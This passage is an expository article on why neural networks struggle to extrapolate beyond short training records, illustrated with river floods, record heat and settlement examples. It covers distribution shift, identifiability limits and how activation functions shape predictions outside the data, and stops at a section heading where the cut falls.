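# How neural networks generalise beyond their training data when records are short and processes change

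## Short data records, changing processes and the meaning of extrapolation

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a computer tunes until the function reproduces a set of examples. Scientists and engineers use such networks to forecast rivers, weather and much else, and the examples often come from records only a few decades long. Extrapolation means predicting for conditions outside the region that those examples cover.

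A town beside a river with 40 years of daily measurements may want to know what a flood larger than any in the record would look like. Hydrologists describe a flood by its return period, the inverse of its yearly probability, so a 100-year flood has a 1% chance each year. If the yearly peaks come independently from one unchanging distribution, the chance that 40 years pass without a 100-year flood is $0.99^{40}$, or about 67%, and there is a 50% chance that the next 40 years will bring a larger flood than the last 40 did. The margin can be very large. *Machine learning applications for weather and climate need greater focus on extremes* (Watson, 2022) cites rain-fed floods in the United States at more than 20 times the 10-year level, and one at 200 times.

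In *Unveiling the limits of deep learning models in hydrological extrapolation tasks*, Baste, Klotz and colleagues (2025) used a Swiss dataset that runs from 1981 to 2020. They trained an LSTM, a network that reads a sequence of days and carries a memory forward, on ten of those years from 196 catchments (a catchment is the land that drains to one gauge). It did very well on five later years, with a median score of 0.84, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the river's average flow. Yet the trained network cannot output more than 73 mm of runoff a day, however much rain falls, even though its training data include a flood of 183 mm on the Chli Schliere stream in August 2005.

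### What training minimises and what a test score measures

How can a model with that score have that ceiling? Write $x_i$ for the inputs on day $i$ (the past year's rain and temperature, say) and $y_i$ for the measured flow. A loss function $\ell$ turns the gap between prediction and measurement into a penalty, most often the square of the gap. Training searches for the function $f$ that makes the average penalty over all $n$ examples as small as possible:

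$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(y_i, f(x_i)\big)$$

Suppose a model's typical error is 1 mm a day over a 40-year record, or about 14,600 days, but it misses the one great flood by 50 mm. The squared miss is 2,500, which adds only 0.17 to an average squared error of about 1, so the root-mean-square error rises from 1.00 to 1.08. If the test period had no great flood, the model's failure to predict such floods would not affect the error at all. Watson makes the same complaint about weather and climate studies, where mistakes in the extremes barely affect error statistics over a whole dataset. Many of those studies also use "extreme" for the 90th to 99th percentile of daily values, which are exceeded on average once every 10 to 100 days.

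Modellers guard against memorisation by holding back some examples and scoring the network on them. A good score shows that the network has learned something general about days like those in the data record. It is little evidence of how the network will perform on other days, because the held-out examples also come from the training distribution, the probability distribution that the modeller treats as the source of the examples. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin, 2026) notes that the mathematical guarantees behind this practice typically require the test and training distributions to be identical. It argues that a flexible network behaves arbitrarily outside the training distribution, because it assumes almost nothing about the process.

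Many functions fit the same data record equally well but differ beyond it. A network's structure and training favour some of these functions over others, so its extrapolation is not entirely arbitrary. This preference is called the network's inductive bias, and it is not guaranteed to match how the river behaves.

### Four situations that are easy to confuse

Some events are rare but present in the data. A five-year flood occurs about eight times in a 40-year record, so the network has examples to learn from, though averaging the error over all training examples gives them little weight. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 73 peer-reviewed papers and found that data-driven weather models are generally competitive with numerical models on extremes of this sort.

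Other events lie outside the observed range, such as a day with more rain than any in the data record. Engelke and colleagues distinguish values outside the support, the set of conditions to which the training distribution gives any probability, from values that are possible but absent from a finite sample, such as a 100-year flood that did not occur in a 40-year record. It can also be that only the output lies outside the observed range. In *Neural Networks for Extreme Quantile Regression*, Pasche and Engelke (2022) show that with 1,000 observations and no further assumptions, an estimate of a very high level cannot exceed the largest observation, so it is too low.

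A new combination of familiar values is harder to spot than a single value outside the training range. Deep snow is ordinary in March and a violent rainstorm is ordinary in July, but if no day in the data record had both, a model given both has no example to go on, even though each input is within its range. Šola, Shen and Bühlmann (2026), in *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions*, study the simplest version of this problem, where only one input is active in each training example but several are active in the test. Drug researchers face this when they know the effect of each drug alone and want to predict the effect of the pair. An interaction proportional to the product of the two doses is zero in every training example, so the training data cannot determine its size. Standard neural-network methods performed poorly in their tests. When Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues removed strong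 tropical cyclones from a weather network's training data, the data still contained very low pressures and violent winds from storms outside the tropics. The network nevertheless failed on the strongest tropical cyclones, where pressure and wind are related differently.

The relation between input and output can also change. After a town paves a hillside, 30 mm of rain that used to soak into the ground runs into the river. Every value is still within its old range, but the 40 years of data, though plentiful, describe how the river responded to rain before the paving.

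Statisticians classify such changes by factoring the joint probability of inputs and outputs as $p(x,y)=p(x)\,p(y\mid x)$. Covariate shift is a change in $p(x)$, the frequency of different inputs, while $p(y\mid x)$, the relation between inputs and outputs, stays the same. An example is a river where heavy autumn storms become twice as common but any given storm produces the same flow as before. Concept shift is a change in $p(y\mid x)$, as with the paved hillside. Both are forms of non-stationarity, meaning change over time in the probabilities or relationships that generate the data. Both make new data out-of-distribution, that is, drawn from a different distribution than the training data, even if no value breaks a record. Record floods will also occur without either shift, in a river whose climate and landscape do not change.

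Which of the two shifts occurs depends on the inputs the model receives. If the paved area is one of them, paving produces a new input value instead of a changed relation. This helps only if the paved area varied during the 40 years. If it stayed constant, the new value lies in a direction in which the data do not vary, and *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024) treats this as a separate and probably harder problem than going further along a familiar direction.

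Measurements do not always show whether a change is covariate shift or concept shift. Pasche and Engelke describe a structural break in the 1990s in the flow of the Aare at Bern, with no clearly defined cause. The break would be covariate shift if rainfall changed and concept shift if the catchment changed. In August 2005 the Aare passed the 100-year level that they estimate from the years 1930–1958, but we cannot tell from one such flood whether the river had changed or the flood was due to chance.

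### "Outside the data" when there are many inputs

With one input, "outside the data" means above the maximum or below the minimum. With many inputs, it is harder to define. The usual geometric definition uses the convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of the training points, with non-negative weights that add up to one. In two dimensions, this is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. Prediction inside the hull counts as interpolation, and prediction outside it as extrapolation.

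*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) shows that, under this definition, nearly all prediction from high-dimensional inputs is extrapolation. It starts from a theorem about points drawn uniformly from a ball in $d$ dimensions. As $d$ grows, the chance that a new point falls inside the hull of $N$ earlier points tends to 1 if $N$ is above $2^{d/2}/d$, and to 0 if $N$ is below it. For 100 dimensions the threshold is about 11 trillion examples. As a rough guide, the river's 14,600 days are enough for up to about 38 inputs. The Swiss LSTM has 1,825, because it reads five weather variables on each of 365 days. Those inputs are correlated, so the comparison is crude, but the gap is very large.

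This is because most of the volume of a high-dimensional ball is near its surface. In 100 dimensions, the outermost 5% of the radius contains 99.4% of the volume. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already concluded that high-dimensional generalisation requires extrapolation in this sense, even when the distribution does not change.

The same is true of real data. Balestriero and colleagues took the 512 numbers with which a trained image network summarises a photograph, picked a few at random, and measured what share of test photographs fell inside the hull of a million training photographs. The share was 90% with 10 numbers, 26% with 20 and 1% with 30. Networks still classify photographs outside the hull well, so the authors conclude that hull membership does not indicate how well a network will perform.

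A record flood is still unusual, even though networks routinely extrapolate beyond the convex hull of the training data. A point lies outside the hull exactly when some weighted sum of its inputs is higher than at every training point. With 1,825 inputs there are endless possible sums, and an ordinary day will set a record in one of them, such as the rain 40 days ago minus twice the sunshine 200 days ago, plus many other terms. Almost none of these sums matters to the river, but the total rain of the past three days matters a great deal, so a record in that total is a different kind of novelty.

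A smaller example is the days of the year arranged around a circle. If we remove 15 June, it lies outside the convex hull of the other days, because a straight line from 14 June to 16 June cuts inside the circle. Yet a prediction for that day would not be risky.

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, tested this with small networks that classify images. The last internal layer of each network had 128 numbers, but reducing them to eight or even four preserved its accuracy and placed nearly all test images inside the convex hull of the training data. With 16 numbers, about half the test images fell inside, so images inside and outside the hull could be compared. Distance to the nearest training example predicted well whether the network classified an image correctly, while hull membership was an unreliable predictor. These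 results may not carry over from image classification to flood forecasting, where someone would also have to choose which quantities to use when measuring distance.

How well a network extrapolates depends on the smoothness of the function it is learning as well as on the distance from the training data. In *Into the danger zone*, Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026) study networks trained on inputs inside a box and tested in a larger one. They prove that, for a class of very smooth functions, the error apart from the effect of noise can shrink towards zero as training examples are added, even if every test point lies outside the training box. The larger the test box, the smoother the function has to be. A river's behaviour may well not be smooth enough if the river spills over its banks at a certain height.

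### Local and global records

An event can also be new in one place and familiar in another. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026), a study of weather forecasts, defines a local heat record as the highest temperature for one grid cell and one calendar month between 1979 and 2021. The temperatures come from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. The study measures how far a new value exceeds the old record by dividing the margin by the year-to-year standard deviation of that month's maximum. If the record is 40 °C and the standard deviation is 1.5 °C, then 43 °C is two standard deviations above the record.

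Local records are common. Messori and colleagues quote a count of 162,751 heat records at grid points over land in 2020 alone. Few local records are also global records, which exceed everything in the training data at any location. A network trained on the whole planet can therefore learn about a local record from similar events elsewhere. Rain in Dubai in 2024 reached about twice the regional maximum in the training data, and two data-driven models forecast it up to eight days ahead. Sun and colleagues attribute this to learning from similar events in other regions, which they call translocation.

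The same distinction applies to rivers. A flood of 100 mm a day would be a local record on many Swiss streams but is far below the Chli Schliere's 183 mm. However, the LSTM cannot predict more than 73 mm a day, so having a larger flood in the training data does not ensure that the model can predict one of 100 mm.

### Kinds of model and kinds of forecast

The Swiss LSTM is a purely data-driven model, which means it learns the relation between inputs and outputs from data, with no process equations built in. A physics-based model computes outcomes from such equations, usually with some parameters fitted to data. The main example in weather is the Integrated Forecasting System of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). A hybrid model combines learned parts with equations or constraints based on knowledge of the process. Baste and colleagues built one in which an LSTM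 sets 210 parameters a day for a conventional water-balance model, which then computes the flow.

Calling weather models "purely data-driven" can be misleading. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) points out that the leading data-driven models depend on physics-based models for their training data and generally for their starting conditions too.

A deterministic forecast gives one value for each quantity, while an ensemble forecast gives a set of possible outcomes in which more probable outcomes appear more often. Suppose tomorrow's flow has a 90% chance of being 20 mm and a 10% chance of being 100 mm, which gives an average of 28 mm. A network trained on squared error estimates this average, as Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) explain in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*. Even a perfect network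 would therefore output 28 mm. If the flood comes, this forecast is 72 mm too low, and someone who evaluates the network only on floods will conclude that it cannot extrapolate. The error would be the same even if the training data contained a thousand such floods. A good ensemble of 50 members would show the flood in about five of them.

### The claim under test

People who say that purely data-driven models cannot extrapolate reliably may mean that the models' predictions go badly wrong outside their training data, or that physics-based models do better there. Either claim can be true without the other, since a physics-based model can also fail to predict a record flood.

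Messori and colleagues conclude that physics-based models still forecast record-breaking weather better than AI models. But only a handful of the 73 papers they review address such events explicitly, and almost all evaluations of these events use deterministic models. Two studies, one by Van Velthoven and colleagues and one by Wessel and colleagues, compared AI ensembles with ECMWF's ensemble on the weather of 2022, and in both the AI ensembles forecast record heat better. Both studies used proper scores, whose expected value is best when the forecaster states the true probabilities. Wessel and colleagues also checked calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often events happen.

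Several kinds of evidence bear on the claim, and they have different weaknesses. Mathematical proofs are certain, but only for functions that meet their assumptions. Retraining a network without the extremes isolates what those examples contributed, but it handicaps the network in a way no forecaster would choose. Researchers can also test a network on invented storms that go as far beyond the data as they like. In *HydroTuring* (2026), for example, a flood-forecasting network turned only 35 of 526 mm of added rain into runoff. However, no gauge has measured the true runoff from such a storm, so researchers must judge the result by physical reasoning. Scored forecasts can be checked against measurements, but most of the record-breaking events they cover are only local records. Models already in use when conditions changed come closest to the town's problem, but researchers have the least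 control over what changed.

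## Theory: what a finite data record leaves undetermined

No data record covers every condition that a river or an atmosphere can reach. The case against trusting a network beyond its data starts from that fact and has four steps:

1. A data record covers a limited window of conditions, for example daily rainfall between 0 and 90 mm.
2. For any process that fits the data in the window, infinitely many others fit them just as well and differ from it outside the window by as much as you like.
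3. Everything a modeller can compute from the data, including the error on held-out days, comes out nearly the same whichever of these processes produced them.
4. The trained network still outputs one definite value for a day with 150 mm of rain, so something other than the data must have selected that value.

Any guarantee about the 150 mm day therefore rests on an assumption that the data record cannot test.

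We can prove the second step by adding $r\max(0, x-b)$ to a function that fits the data, where $b$ is the upper edge of the window. The added term is zero inside the window and has slope $r$ above it, where $r$ can be any number. Some rivers behave like this, because the water stays in its channel up to a certain height and then spills over. Forty years of perfect measurements below that height contain no information about $r$.

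A sceptic might reply that kinks like this are contrived and that most natural processes are smooth. But smoothness does not settle the matter. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, compare the function $\sin(x)$ with its ninth-degree Taylor polynomial,

$$T_9(x)=x-\frac{x^3}{3!}+\frac{x^5}{5!}-\frac{x^7}{7!}+\frac{x^9}{9!}$$

on a window from $-\pi$ to $\pi$. Both functions are perfectly smooth.

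| $x$ | $\sin(x)$ | $T_9(x)$ |
|---|---|---|
| $\pi/2$ | 1 | 1.000004 |
| $\pi$ (edge of the window) | 0 | 0.007 |
| $3\pi/2$ | −1 | −0.44 |
| $2\pi$ | 0 | 11.9 |
| $3\pi$ | 0 | 796 |

Aguilar and colleagues trained one network on values of the sine and another of the same kind on values of the polynomial. Inside the window, each network's average error was under 1% of the typical value. Between $\pi$ and $3\pi$, the network trained on the sine was off by 156%, and the one trained on the polynomial by 101%. Both networks continued along a smooth curve that levels off, which matches neither process. That curve came from the network's structure and training (a network built from ReLU units would have continued in a straight line).

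The better-known no-free-lunch theorems also conclude that learning needs assumptions, but they consider all possible functions and no longer apply under a mild assumption such as smoothness. Aguilar and colleagues point out that their result holds with just two smooth candidates, and that only data from outside the window can overcome it.

### What noise hides

The sine and the polynomial differ slightly inside the window, so exact measurements would distinguish them. If two functions this smooth agree exactly on any interval, they agree everywhere. This is why Adcock and colleagues could prove that networks can learn to extrapolate very smooth functions, apart from the effect of noise.

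Real measurements are noisy, however, and Aguilar and colleagues prove a limit for that case. Let $\varepsilon_W$ be the root-mean-square difference between two candidate processes over the window, $n$ the number of measurements, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of independent, normally distributed noise. Whatever method someone uses to decide which process produced the data, its chance of being right, for whichever candidate it handles worse, is at most

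$$\Phi\left(\frac{\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon_W}{2\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. At zero this is 0.5, which is no better than tossing a coin.

The proof uses the fact that the worse of two success rates cannot exceed their average. For fixed inputs, each candidate predicts a list of $n$ values, and the noise affects both lists equally. The best possible test chooses the list closer to the measurements, and its success rate depends only on the distance between the lists relative to the noise. Averaging this success rate over the possible inputs gives the formula.

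For the sine and the polynomial, $\varepsilon_W$ is about 0.0015. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, then 1,000 measurements inside the window give at most a 59% chance of choosing correctly between the two, and a 95% chance takes at least 51,000. A single measurement outside the window, at $3\pi/2$, would give a 99.7% chance.

The limit does not apply when data are plentiful and noise is small, and Aguilar and colleagues say their sine experiments meet both conditions. The usual method of choosing between models is cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the data and scores each candidate on it. Even in these experiments, it wrongly chose a polynomial over the periodic model in 56 of 300 trials. When the held-out data came from just beyond the training window, the choice was right every time.

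### Rare events in a short data record

A short data record may also fail to show how often extreme conditions occur. A 100-year flood has a 1% probability of occurring in any given year, but counting such floods in the town's 40-year record cannot produce that estimate. If the record contains none, the estimated yearly probability is zero, and if it contains one, the estimate is already 2.5%.

Suppose the 40 years contain no flood high enough to top the town's levee. If such a flood has a yearly probability $p$, the chance of 40 years without one is $(1-p)^{40}$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about 7.2%. At the 95% level, then, the data are compatible with anything from a flood that never comes to one that comes every 14 years on average. Medical researchers face the same problem when a small trial has no adverse events, and *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends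 a similar calculation. The town would need about 298 years without such a flood to lower the upper limit on $p$ to 1%.

Hydrologists get more information from the data by fitting a probability distribution to all the yearly peaks, including the small ones, but the result is still imprecise. For the Big Piney River in Missouri, the 90% range for the 100-year flood runs from 36,600 to 56,400 cubic feet per second, according to the US Geological Survey explainer *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row*.

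The fitted distribution is itself an assumption. Engelke and colleagues favour one with a mathematical justification. For a large majority of well-known distributions, values above a high threshold $u$ approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution, which has a scale $s$ and a shape $\gamma$. If floods exceed the threshold once a year on average, the 100-year level is

$$u+\frac{s}{\gamma}\left(100^{\gamma}-1\right)$$

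The 100-year flood is $u+4.6s$ when $\gamma$ is close to zero and $u+9.9s$ when $\gamma$ is 0.3, which is about twice as far above the threshold $u$. But with 40 floods above the threshold, the standard error of $\gamma$ is between about 0.15 and 0.2, so 40 floods are often too few to distinguish these two cases.

### Trend or slow natural variation?

All of this arithmetic assumes that the probabilities stay the same. Suppose a yearly maximum follows a normal distribution and its mean rises by one standard deviation. The level that used to have a 1% chance of being exceeded each year was 2.33 standard deviations above the old mean but is only 1.33 above the new one, so that chance rises to about 9%. For a 1-in-1,000 level, the chance rises from 0.1% to 1.8%, a larger relative increase. The size of the effect depends on the distribution. Under the Gumbel distribution, which has a heavier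 upper tail and which hydrologists often use for flood peaks, the same shift raises the 1% chance to only about 3.6%.

The town would first have to find out whether the mean is rising. If the yearly values are independent, a straight line fitted to 40 of them gives an estimate of the total change with a standard error of about 0.55 standard deviations. The usual significance test would therefore detect a real rise of one standard deviation a little less than half the time.

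In real records, each year's value often depends on the previous year's, because groundwater and ocean temperatures carry over. If the correlation between successive years is 0.5, the standard error grows to roughly 0.9. A test that ignores this correlation will give a significant result for more than a fifth of series with no trend, instead of the intended 5%.

In some series, correlations may fade so slowly that natural swings can last for decades. This is called long memory, or long-term persistence. Cohn and Lins (2005), in *Nature's style*, used simulations to show that tests which ignore it greatly overstate the significance of trends. They suggest it may be better to admit that statistical significance is meaningless for poorly understood systems.

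A less drastic response is to estimate how large a trend natural variation could produce by itself. *The significance of trends in long-term correlated records* (2014) calculates the range that contains 95% of the apparent trends in model series with the same persistence and no outside influence. Only the part of a measured trend that lies beyond this range must have an external cause. But analysts have to estimate the persistence from the same series, and *Estimating trends in the global mean temperature record* (2016) explains why this is hard. If the true trend is curved and the analyst assumes a straight line, the leftover curvature looks like slow natural variation. The evidence for long memory therefore depends strongly on the assumed trend, and the paper concludes that 136 yearly temperatures cannot definitively settle whether long memory exists.

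The town has 40 yearly values. A rise over those years could be part of a lasting trend or the upward half of a slow swing, and floods over the next 40 years would be very different in the two cases.

### A theorem about models that never saw an extreme

What happens to a model's statistics when its training data contain no extremes? Chang and Sapsis (2025), in *Extreme Event Aware (η-) Learning*, prove a theorem about this. Let $y(x)$ be the true output for input $x$, $\hat y(x)$ the model's output, and $\mu$ the probability distribution of the inputs. Let $E$ be the set of inputs that lead to extreme outputs, with a total probability of at most $\delta$. The theorem covers what they call data-consistent estimators. These are models for which, when no training example lies in $E$,

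$$\left|\int_{\text{outside }E}(y-\hat y)\,d\mu\right|\;\le\; C\left|\int_{E}(y-\hat y)\,d\mu\right|\quad\text{with } C<1$$

The model's net error over all ordinary conditions, weighted by how often they occur, is smaller than its net error over the extremes.

Suppose the $n$ training inputs are independent draws from $\mu$, the outputs have finite averages, and $n\le \log p/\log(1-\delta)$. Then, with probability at least $p$,

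$$W_1\;\ge\;(1-C)\left|\int_{E}(y-\hat y)\,d\mu\right|$$

Here $W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance between the true distribution of outputs and the model's, which is the average distance probability must move to turn one into the other. The condition on $n$ ensures that the training data probably contain no extremes. With $\delta=1\%$ and $p=67\%$, it allows 40 yearly values, as in the town's case.

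The bound holds because the distance between two distributions is at least the difference between their averages. That difference is the net error over the extremes plus the net error over ordinary conditions, and the ordinary error can cancel at most a share $C$ of the extreme error. Suppose a model puts the yearly peak 50 mm too low in the 1% of years with extreme floods, which contributes 0.5 mm to the difference. If all other years contribute a net error of 0.1 mm, then $C$ is 0.2 and the distance is at least 0.4 mm. Eliminating the error in ordinary years would raise this minimum to 0.5 mm.

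The theorem, titled "Fundamental Limitation of Data Scarcity", shows that missing the extremes distorts the whole distribution of outputs, however good the model is on ordinary days. This is a weaker result than the title might suggest, because the theorem's definition already assumes that the model does worse on the extremes. If a model predicts them well, the theorem does not imply a large gap. The bound also shrinks to zero if the model is too high on some extremes and too low on others. To address the distortion, Chang and Sapsis supply the missing statistics as an assumption during training.

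### A bound on the error under new conditions

Sometimes modellers have inputs from the new conditions but no outcomes, such as projections of future weather without future river flows. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out what can be guaranteed in that situation for yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a river will flood tomorrow. Let $S$ stand for the old conditions, $T$ for the new ones, and $H$ for the set of classifiers that the modeller is choosing from. With 95% probability, every classifier $h$ in $H$ satisfies

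$$\varepsilon_T(h)\;\le\;\varepsilon_S(h)+\tfrac12\,\hat d_{H\Delta H}+4\sqrt{\frac{2v\log(2m)+\log 40}{m}}+\lambda$$

- $\varepsilon_T(h)$ is the share of wrong answers under the new conditions, which is what the town wants to know.
- $\varepsilon_S(h)$ is the share of wrong answers under the old conditions. Held-out days give a good estimate of it.
- $\hat d_{H\Delta H}$ measures how different the old and new inputs look to the classifiers in $H$. For each pair of classifiers, compare how often they disagree on old days and on new days; the measure is twice the largest difference. It needs weather from the new conditions but no flood observations. In practice, modellers approximate such measures by training a classifier to tell old days from new ones.
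- The square root allows for having only $m$ days of weather from each set of conditions. The number $v$, called the VC dimension, measures how flexible the classifiers are.
- $\lambda$ is the error under the old conditions plus the error under the new ones, for the single classifier in $H$ that makes this sum smallest.

The last term, $\lambda$, is the only one that nobody can estimate without outcomes from the new conditions. On the paved hillside, the rain is the same as before, so $\hat d_{H\Delta H}$ is close to zero, and the classifier still scores well on old days. But $\lambda$ is large, because no classifier that uses only the weather can be right both before and after the paving. Ben-David and colleagues regard a small $\lambda$ as the most relevant case in practice, which is reasonable for their example of sorting spam for a new user. For a river, a small $\lambda$ requires the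 assumption that the catchment still responds to weather in much the same way.

The bound's numerical value is of little use for neural networks, but the bound is more useful as a list of what can go wrong. With 14,600 days of data and a VC dimension of only 10, the square-root term is 0.48, close to the 0.5 error from random guessing. With a VC dimension of 1,000, the term is 4.7, although no error can exceed 1.

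Many methods assume covariate shift, meaning that the relation between input and output stays fixed. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that this assumption is not enough to give any algorithm a guarantee, even when combined with either similar inputs or a small $\lambda$. Similar inputs and a small $\lambda$ together are enough, with or without covariate shift.

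The proof uses the same idea as the sine and the polynomial. In the simplest case, all the old examples lie at odd multiples of some tiny number and all the new ones at even multiples. A simple classifier can barely tell the two sets of inputs apart. Because no input occurs in both sets, a single fixed relation between input and output can give "no" for every old example and "yes" for every new one. Another relation gives "no" for all of them, and the algorithm would receive exactly the same data under either relation. Its error rates on the new examples under the two relations add up to 1, so whatever it answers, it is wrong at least half the time under one of them.

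A popular remedy is to give more weight to the old examples that most resemble the new conditions. The same paper describes two tasks with the same training data. This re-weighting cuts the error from 100% to almost nothing in one task and raises it from almost nothing to 100% in the other.

### How far the argument reaches

These results show that data alone cannot guarantee accurate extrapolation, though a given extrapolation may still be accurate. Aguilar and colleagues also prove that the error outside the window is zero if the assumed form of the process holds everywhere and noise-free data determine its parameters. For example, if a river's flow followed $ax^{\beta}$ exactly, two perfect measurements at different values of $x$ would be enough to determine $a$ and $\beta$ for floods of any size.

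An assumption can also be right without anyone having stated it. Aguilar and colleagues gave values of the sine to TimesFM, a forecasting model pretrained on other time series. It continued them with an error of about 9%, although nobody had indicated that the curve was periodic. When they gave it values of the polynomial, it continued those as a sine wave too, with an error of nearly 100%. Pretraining had in effect supplied an assumption of periodicity, which was correct for the sine but wrong for the polynomial.

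The argument also treats all possible continuations alike, although some are far more plausible than others. A river whose flow doubles with every extra millimetre of rain above 90 mm would fit the town's data, but no hydrologist would find that plausible. That judgement relies on evidence from outside the data record, as the argument requires. Although Ben-David, Luu and colleagues proved impossibility theorems, they write that adapting to new conditions clearly works in practice, and that the open problem is to find assumptions that explain why.

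Physics-based models also rest on assumptions that 40 years of data from one river could not establish. However, measurements in a great many other settings support equations such as the conservation of water, so a record flood in this town is within the range in which people have tested them. Conservation alone does not determine the size of the flood, because it does not specify how much of a 150 mm rainfall reaches the river the same day. That share depends on how fast the soil absorbs water and how the river spreads over its banks. Modellers often tune these parts of the model to the same 40 years of data, so the argument applies to them as much as to a neural network. A network trained on hundreds of other rivers also draws on evidence from outside the town.

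## Theory and small tests: what trained networks compute outside their data

A trained network's output for a day with 150 mm of rain, more than on any day in its training data, depends largely on its units, the small functions that make it up. A unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant called a bias, and passes the sum $z$ through a fixed activation function. A very common activation function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs $\max(0,z)$, meaning zero when $z$ is negative and $z$ itself when it is positive.

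### ReLU networks continue in a straight line

With one input $x$ and one layer of $m$ such units, a network computes

$$f(x)=c+\sum_{j=1}^{m}a_j\max(0,\,w_jx+b_j)$$

Each unit contributes a line with a single bend, at $x=-b_j/w_j$. Between bends every term is straight, so their sum is straight, and the whole function has at most $m+1$ straight pieces. With two inputs, the pieces are flat facets that meet at creases. Extra layers can add many more facets, but always a finite number. Beyond the last bend, the function continues in a straight line forever.

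This does not tell us how far out the last bend is. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved that predictions approach a straight line quickly, for a two-layer ReLU network (one layer of units and an output layer) trained by gradient descent on squared error. Take any direction $v$ from the origin, the point where all inputs are zero, and move a distance $t$ along it. As $t$ grows,

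$$f\big((t+h)v\big)-f(tv)\;\to\;\beta_v h$$

for any further step $h$, where the slope $\beta_v$ depends on the direction and the training data. The difference between the actual slope and $\beta_v$ shrinks in proportion to $1/t$.

The proof assumes the kernel regime, an idealisation in which the network is infinitely wide, starts from suitably scaled random weights and learns in infinitely small steps. Training then gives the same result as kernel regression, which measures how similar a new input is to each training input and predicts a weighted sum of those similarities. For a two-layer ReLU network, the similarity grows roughly in proportion to the size of the new input, so the prediction does too. *Extrapolation and Spectral Bias of Neural Nets with Hadamard Product* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) extended the result to deeper networks.

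Real networks have finite width, so Xu and colleagues also tested more than 2,000 combinations of task, network and training settings. For each combination, they took 5,000 random directions outwards from the edge of the training data and fitted a straight line to the predictions along each. In more than 96% of cases, the line explained over 99% of the variation. For comparison, a straight line fitted to a parabola over a similar stretch would explain about 96% of its variation.

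Linear extrapolation is correct only if the process is also linear in that direction. Networks trained on 20,000 noise-free values of a quadratic function, a sum of cosines or a sum of square roots all failed outside the training range. The sum of absolute values, $|x_1|+|x_2|+\dots$, is linear in every direction from the origin. Some networks extrapolated it correctly, but others with different settings did not.

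A network can fail to extrapolate even a linear process if it lacks the right training data. Xu and colleagues proved that a two-layer network in the kernel regime learns a linear function everywhere, given enough examples, if the training distribution covers all directions from the origin. The condition matters because a ReLU network can have a different slope in each direction. When one input was constant in the training data, or some inputs were always positive, the networks often failed to extrapolate. Ordinary linear regression would have recovered the function from the positive-only data. A paved area that did not change in 40 years would be a constant input.

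### A parabola and a sinking building

Suppose a network has learned $x^2$ for $x$ between −3 and 3. The true curve has a slope of 6 at $x=3$, so a network that keeps this slope computes $6x-9$ from there on. Other networks have units that saturate, whose output flattens at a fixed limit as their input grows. In an idealised case, such a network would stay near 9, the last value in its data.

| $x$ | True value $x^2$ | Straight line with slope 6 | Constant |
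|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 4 | 16 | 15 | 9 |
| 6 | 36 | 27 | 9 |
| 12 | 144 | 63 | 9 |

The straight line's error is $(x-3)^2$, so its prediction is nearly right just outside the data and gets worse at an increasing rate.

In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained networks of 64 units on this task. One used the sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-z})$, which saturates at 0 and 1. Its output levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other, well above 9, because some of its units saturated only beyond the edge of the data, one by one, and the output kept rising until they all had.

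Another network used the GELU, a smoothed version of the ReLU that is standard in transformers, the networks behind today's language models. A single GELU unit is nearly flat on one side and close to a sloping straight line on the other. Fitting a symmetric curve generally takes units that face both ways, so some units keep growing on each side. The trained network had 34 units facing one way and 30 facing the other, and its slopes far from the data were 5.50 and −5.93. At $x=200$ it output about 1,100, where the true value is 40,000. Of 15 GELU networks of various widths, 14 grew without limit on both sides. Between −6 and 6, however, the GELU network followed the parabola more closely than the ReLU and sigmoid networks did.

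More data reduced the error inside the training range. Rocha and colleagues trained ReLU networks of 12 units on 5, 10, 25 and 150 evenly spaced points. The error fell from 0.399 to 0.052, but the number of bends the network used rose only from 10 to 12. Most of the improvement came from better placement of the bends. None of the added points lay beyond 3, so they could not help place a bend there.

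A ReLU network trained on $|x|$ extrapolates with almost no error if its training data include the corner at zero. A sawtooth also consists of straight pieces, but a network trained on three of its 50 teeth does not reproduce the rest. Rocha and colleagues conclude that a model generalises outside its training distribution only if its computation has the same structure as the process that generated the data. This condition is too strict if the user can accept some error at a moderate distance from the data. The GELU network does not compute a parabola, but its output was still tolerably close to one at twice the training range.

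Kumar (2025), in *A Critical Assessment of PINNs and Operator Learning for Geotechnical Engineering*, ran a similar test with a short data record. The ground under a new building sinks quickly at first and then more and more slowly towards a limit, which was 100 mm in this simulated case. Kumar trained three networks on 20 values from the first two years, and each fitted them with a typical error of 2 to 3 mm. At year 10, when the ground had sunk 99.3 mm in the simulation, the ReLU network predicted about 290 mm and the two networks with saturating units predicted about 60 mm.

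At year 2 the true settlement is 63 mm and is growing by 18 mm a year. A straight line continuing at that rate would reach 210 mm by year 10, so the last linear piece of the ReLU network was also too steep. The slope at the edge of the data is hard to learn from a few points, and any error in the slope causes a prediction error that grows with distance. The predictions of the networks with saturating units levelled off close to the last value in their data. Saturation also explains why the Swiss LSTM cannot output more than 73 mm a day.

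### Trees, polynomial networks and normalisation

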